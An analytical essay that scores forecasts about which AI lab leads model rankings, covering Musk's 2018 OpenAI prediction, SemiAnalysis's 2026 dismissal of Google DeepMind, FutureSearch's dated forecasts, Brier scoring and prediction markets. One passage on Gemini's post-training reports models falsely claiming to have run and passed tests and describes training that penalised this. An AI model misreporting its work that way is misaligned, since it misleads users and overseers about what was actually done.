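On 26 December 2018, ten months after leaving OpenAI, Elon Musk emailed its leaders that, without "a dramatic change in execution and resources", he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google at 0%. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes him as adding, "Not 1%." The Tech Emails Files, an archive of company correspondence, includes his remark that humanity's future was unfortunately in the hands of Demis Hassabis. OpenAI (2024) published the forecast in March 2024, along with Musk's warning that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that the work needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

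Musk's reasoning was about money, and OpenAI's other founders largely shared it. They had concluded in 2017 that building AGI would cost billions of dollars a year, but the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else. Musk also had his own plan to promote. In February 2018 he had endorsed an email proposing that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla and use it as a "cash cow", which the email's writer saw as the only way to reach Google-scale capital within a decade.

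The forecast is hard to grade because it was conditional. OpenAI did change within months, setting up its capped-profit company in March 2019 and taking $1 billion from Microsoft that July. If that was the dramatic change Musk had in mind, his 0% never applied. But Musk had also named an amount, and OpenAI did not come close to it. Microsoft had put in about $3 billion by the time ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, less than $1 billion a year. By that standard, Musk was wrong, because OpenAI became relevant without the resources he thought essential.

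Musk wrongly assumed that OpenAI had to match Google's spending. It only had to pay for a few large language models while DeepMind was spending its money on other things, and outside estimates put the cost of GPT-3's final training run at about $5 million. He was right about the longer term, since OpenAI's compute for 2026 costs about $50 billion.

Musk had overrated DeepMind before. In a February 2016 email that OpenAI later released, he wrote that the probability of DeepMind creating a "deep mind" was rising every year, though it might not pass 50% in two to three years. He did not define the term, but by 2019 DeepMind had nothing close to general intelligence.

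### SemiAnalysis writes off Google

On 7 August 2026, two days after Google announced Hassabis's move, Kan and colleagues wrote for SemiAnalysis that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and that its odds of reaching the state of the art again "have dropped to zero". They also repeated a forecast from a July note to clients that Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI would both probably have better models than Google by the end of the year.

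They mainly criticized Google for lacking conviction. They argued that labs that expect AGI soon try to get every chip they can, but Google was selling large numbers of its chips to Anthropic. They also wrote that most of Gemini's best reinforcement-learning researchers had left. They called Gemini 3.5 Flash a flop and had heard that 3.5 Pro was only about as good as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the previous November. In their view, the departing leaders were obviously not excited about Gemini 4.

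Kan and colleagues also pointed to slowing demand. The number of tokens that developers ran through Google's own Gemini service grew by 60% in the first quarter of 2026 and 38% in the second. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the service added 6 billion tokens a minute in each quarter, rising from 10 billion to 16 billion and then 22 billion.

They considered the opposite argument, that the old leadership was clearly failing and a new team starting afresh, perhaps strengthened by buying a start-up, might have a better chance. They rejected it because they blamed Google's slow, timid and bureaucratic culture for the failure, and a new leader would inherit that culture.

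Other writers quickly adopted the verdict. Pesce's *And Then There Were Two* repeated the zero and treated the frontier as a contest between OpenAI and Anthropic. Turing Post's more cautious account that summer, which held up much better, described Google as behind and internally divided but spending heavily to catch up.

### Did Google reach the state of the art?

Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Intelligence Index on 28 October, less than 12 weeks after the SemiAnalysis article. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), it scored 59 and led on four of the index's nine tests. The answer is less clear on other measures:

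| Measure | Did a Gemini 4 model come first? |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Yes, from 28 October to 9 November |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | No, Carbon came second with 59 to Claude Opus 5.5's 62 |
| Arena, overall ranking | Yes, in early October and again in mid-November |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | No, GPT-6 Astra led until Claude Fable 5.2 passed it |

Carbon's lead on the Intelligence Index was also narrow and short. Artificial Analysis (2026) had put Opus 5.5 at 58 and GPT-6 Astra at 57 the day before. Carbon kept first place for 12 days, until Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude Fable 5.2 登顶世界第一，一夜斩杀 Opus 5.5* (2026) reported the next morning in Beijing. 虎嗅网's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) reports that Google launched Carbon first to a few cybersecurity organisations and partners, without a date for consumers, and that developers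 found it two to four times slower than Argon.

SemiAnalysis's prediction was wrong by the measure it had used. Kan and colleagues had cited Artificial Analysis's data to show how far Gemini had fallen, and Google then had the highest score on Artificial Analysis's index. That was only one index, though, and Google held the top score briefly, with a model that few people could use.

The index's revision worked against Google's existing model, although its timing invites suspicion because Artificial Analysis replaced several tests on 27 October, one day before Carbon came out. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) shows Argon level with GPT-6 Astra at 53 on the old version, while on the new one it trailed Astra by 50 to 57. Carbon scored 59 on the new version, two points above Astra.

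The forecast about Meta and SpaceXAI was true in early September, but on overall quality it was failing with less than four weeks of the year left. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis ranked both companies, along with the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai, ahead of Google. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) shows that by mid-November Meta's Muse Wonder was third on Arena with 1511 points, behind Carbon with 1526 and Argon with 1522, and no SpaceXAI model was in the top eight. Both companies still beat Carbon on AA-Briefcase, the test of long business projects, so someone who cared only about that kind of work could defend the forecast.

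### Where the argument went wrong

Many of the facts in the SemiAnalysis article were right. Arthur Douillard, a Google DeepMind researcher, said that some of the problems had been real and that Gemini's reinforcement learning team had kept printed copies of the article on their desks as motivation. APPSO's *给Gemini道歉，请自觉排队* (2026) reports that Dylan Patel, one of the article's four writers, apologised publicly after seeing Carbon's results. On 20 November SemiAnalysis followed with a joke form apologising to Google, addressed to Hassabis. The reasons ticked on it included having read only posts on X and having a roommate at Anthropic. Hassabis accepted the apology.

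The argument failed when applied to Google's next model rather than its current ones. On 22 July, more than two weeks before the article, Sundar Pichai had told investors that Google had begun its most ambitious pretraining run yet. He added that management had concentrated a lot of compute on Gemini 4 and wanted to release new versions almost monthly. Google was selling chips to its competitors while also giving its next flagship model the compute it needed, which the argument about conviction had treated as nearly impossible. Kan and colleagues also misread the departures of Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, who could have left for other reasons while Gemini 4 was going well.

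The loss of reinforcement-learning staff was a more serious objection, but enough capable people remained. In November Melvin Johnson, who then led Gemini's post-training, described how they had improved its coding. About 100,000 Google employees use the company's coding tool, Antigravity, every day. Johnson's team had them compare candidate models blind on their real work, then turned the models' failures into new training tasks. The team also checked what a model claimed to have done against the record of its actions. A model could earn partial credit for honestly reporting half-finished work, but it received a heavy penalty if it claimed to have passed tests it had never run. Johnson said the rate of made-up claims on one difficult internal test fell from 8% in a baseline model to about 1.5% in Carbon.

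The optimistic case that Kan and colleagues rejected was not quite right either. It depended on a new team starting over, but Gemini 4 came mostly from work begun under the old team. Both sides of their argument overstated the importance of the reorganisation.

### FutureSearch's dates

FutureSearch, a company that produces forecasts with AI, published its own predictions on 5 August, which are easier to grade because they include dates and ranges. Its median date for Gemini 4's public release was 15 June 2027, with an 80% interval from 15 March 2027 to 15 February 2028. By FutureSearch's own grading, Gemini 4 Argon reached the public on 13 October 2026, eight months before the median and five months before the interval began.

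FutureSearch had expected Argon's pretraining, which began in late July, to take at least 100 days, as is usual for runs of that size, followed by months of post-training and a 30-day government review. Its main comparison was GPT-6, which had finished pretraining in March and was still unreleased in August. Argon was released publicly 83 days after Pichai's announcement, less time than FutureSearch had allowed for pretraining alone.

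The most likely explanation is that the steps overlapped. A lab can start post-training a version of the model from partway through pretraining while the main run continues. FutureSearch reran its forecast to account for this, but the median barely moved. Google may also have started the run before Pichai mentioned it. Most industry watchers expected Gemini 4 in November or December, which was off by only a month or two.

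In June, FutureSearch forecast that Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive around 1 July, with an 80% interval ending on 6 August, but Google never released the model. FutureSearch concluded that delays were normal for Google in 2026, which led it to set the dates in its next forecast too late. A well-calibrated forecaster would miss two independent 80% intervals only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), though two forecasts about one company in one summer are hardly independent.

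FutureSearch's forecast for when a Gemini model would next lead the Intelligence Index became outdated even faster. On 16 October, after grading the first forecast, FutureSearch put the median at around November 2027, with an 80% interval starting on 20 February 2027, but Carbon took first place 12 days later.

The October forecast relied partly on Argon's ninth place. That rank made Google look further behind than it was, because one rival model can fill several rows at different effort settings. At its launch, Argon was level with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best model. FutureSearch also doubted, based on its own tests, that any Gemini model before Gemini 3 Pro had been at the frontier. But Artificial Analysis' *Overview of Google I/O benchmarking results* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro level with OpenAI's o3 at the top in June 2025. A different choice of test would therefore have suggested that Google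 returns to first place fairly often.

A third forecast did better. In August, FutureSearch gave Gemini 4 a 64% chance of reaching the index's top five before 2028. It multiplied a 90% chance of release by a 72% chance of ranking that high, then made a small adjustment. For this forecast, it gave weight to Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro having both taken first place at launch.

### Scoring a forecast

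The Brier score, a standard way to grade such probabilities, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 0% scores (0 − 1)² = 1, the worst possible score, and a forecast of 10% scores 0.81. If the event does not happen, the same forecasts score 0 and 0.01. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

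An 80% interval normally starts on the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 10% chance, so FutureSearch's intervals can go into the same table.

| Forecast | Probability | Result by 5 December 2026 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kan and colleagues: Google reaches the state of the art again, on the Intelligence Index | 0% | Happened | 1 |
| The same forecast on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 0% | Has not happened | 0 so far |
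| FutureSearch: Gemini 4 reaches the public by 15 March 2027 | 10% | Happened | 0.81 |
| FutureSearch: a Gemini model leads the Intelligence Index by 20 February 2027 | 10% | Happened | 0.81 |
| FutureSearch: Gemini 4 enters the index's top five before 2028 | 64% | Happened | 0.13 |

Musk's forecast has no score if OpenAI's 2019 changes met his condition, and a score of 1 if they did not. The prediction about Meta and SpaceXAI cannot be scored because "likely" is not a numerical probability.

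Over many forecasts, forecasters score best by giving the probabilities they actually believe. Suppose Google's real chance of returning to first place was 30%. A forecaster who said 30% would expect to score 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, and one who said 0% would expect a worse score of 0.30. But a single result can't show whether a forecaster was bad or unlucky. FutureSearch's three scores depend largely on one surprise, that Gemini 4 arrived early and was good, so they are closer to one test than to three.

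The Brier score penalizes false certainty fairly lightly, since a forecast of 0% scores only 0.19 worse than one of 10% when the event happens. Under a logarithmic score, −ln *p*, the penalty is 2.3 for a forecast of 10% and infinite for 0%. An infinite penalty suits a forecast of 0%, because someone who really believed it would bet any sum against the event. Kan and colleagues may have meant something like 3%, in which case their Brier score would be 0.94.

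Their forecast also had no deadline. Google could prove it wrong in any month, but no amount of time could prove it right.

### How long a lead usually lasts

Forecasters can start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. The Intelligence Index provides one for the year after Gemini 3 Pro came out. The table tracks leads by company, so one Anthropic model replacing another does not end a lead. A lead ends when another company draws level and then moves ahead. If the old leader never regained sole first place after the tie, the new leader's days start from the tie. Some dates are model release dates.

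| First place from | Company | Model | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 56 |
| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 |
| 19 February 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 |
| 23 April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | About 38 |
| Late May 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 and successors | About 150 |
| 28 October 2026 | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 12 |
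| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not over by early December |

Several of these leads included a tie. Aigazine's *AI Model Index Shows Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Leading* shows the two models tied at 73. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* then reported GPT-5.2 alone in first place on a new version of the index in January. Gemini 3.1 Pro shared first place with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 in April, according to 虎嗅网. lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* shows Opus 4.8 one point ahead of GPT-5.5 on 31 May, the date used to count the days.

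The seven completed leads had a median length of 38 days and an average of 51. The Decoder's longer record, which begins in February 2024, had a median of about seven weeks, so the two counts roughly agree. Anthropic's five months in the lead raise the average. In that time it replaced its own leading model several times, including with Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. That day, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026) reported a score of 66 for Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis later announced that GPT-6 Astra had tied Fable 5.1 at 53 on a revised index. If that tie ended Anthropic's lead, the lead had lasted about three months.

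If a lead is equally likely to end on any day, the chance that it lasts at least *t* days is e^(−t/51), which gives 56% for 30 days and 17% for 90. In the table, four of the seven leads (57%) lasted at least 30 days and one (14%) lasted at least 90. The formula fits surprisingly well. However, seven leads is a very small sample, and Artificial Analysis changed its tests several times during the year.

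The SemiAnalysis forecast was extreme compared with the base rate. By the table's count, Google had held the lead for 86 of the 262 days from Gemini 3 Pro's release to 7 August, about a third of the time, not counting the days after 11 December when Gemini 3 Pro was still level with GPT-5.2. Google had taken the lead in two of the six changes, as often as OpenAI or Anthropic. From this record alone, a forecaster would have given Google a good chance of leading again within a year or so. The evidence about chips and departures justified lowering that estimate, perhaps by a lot, but not to zero.

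### Prediction markets

People also bet on which company will have the best model on a set date. On sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi, they trade contracts that pay $1 if a named company is first. If a contract on Google costs 40 cents, traders collectively give Google a roughly 40% chance. These prices can be expected to be informative mainly because traders who think a price is wrong can profit by correcting it.

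A market has to define "best" precisely. In 2025 Polymarket's monthly markets used the highest score on Arena's text ranking at a fixed time on the last day of the month, and broke ties by the alphabetical order of the companies' names. Details like these could affect the result more than the models did. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the price of a bet on OpenAI to lead at the end of that month fell from around 75 cents to under 20 within hours, even though GPT-5 topped Arena's standard ranking. The market used scores without Arena's correction for style, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead, and Google won.

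The same problem would have arisen on 15 November 2026. A market based on Arena would have paid out on Google, because Carbon had the highest score, while one based on the Intelligence Index would have paid out on Anthropic. IT之家 notes that a new model must collect enough votes before Arena lists it, which probably explains why Fable 5.2, released six days earlier, was missing from the top eight. Carbon led Claude Opus 5.5, the highest-ranked Claude model, by only 19 points.

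Nobody appears to have published a record of how accurate these markets have been. A fair test would compare their prices with the rule that the current leader stays first. By the formula above, a leader has an 87% chance of keeping first place for another week, so a market that favours the leader a week before it settles will usually be right even if traders have no special insight. Prices from two or three months before settlement would be a much better test, because the leader will probably change in that time and traders have to judge what each lab has not yet released.
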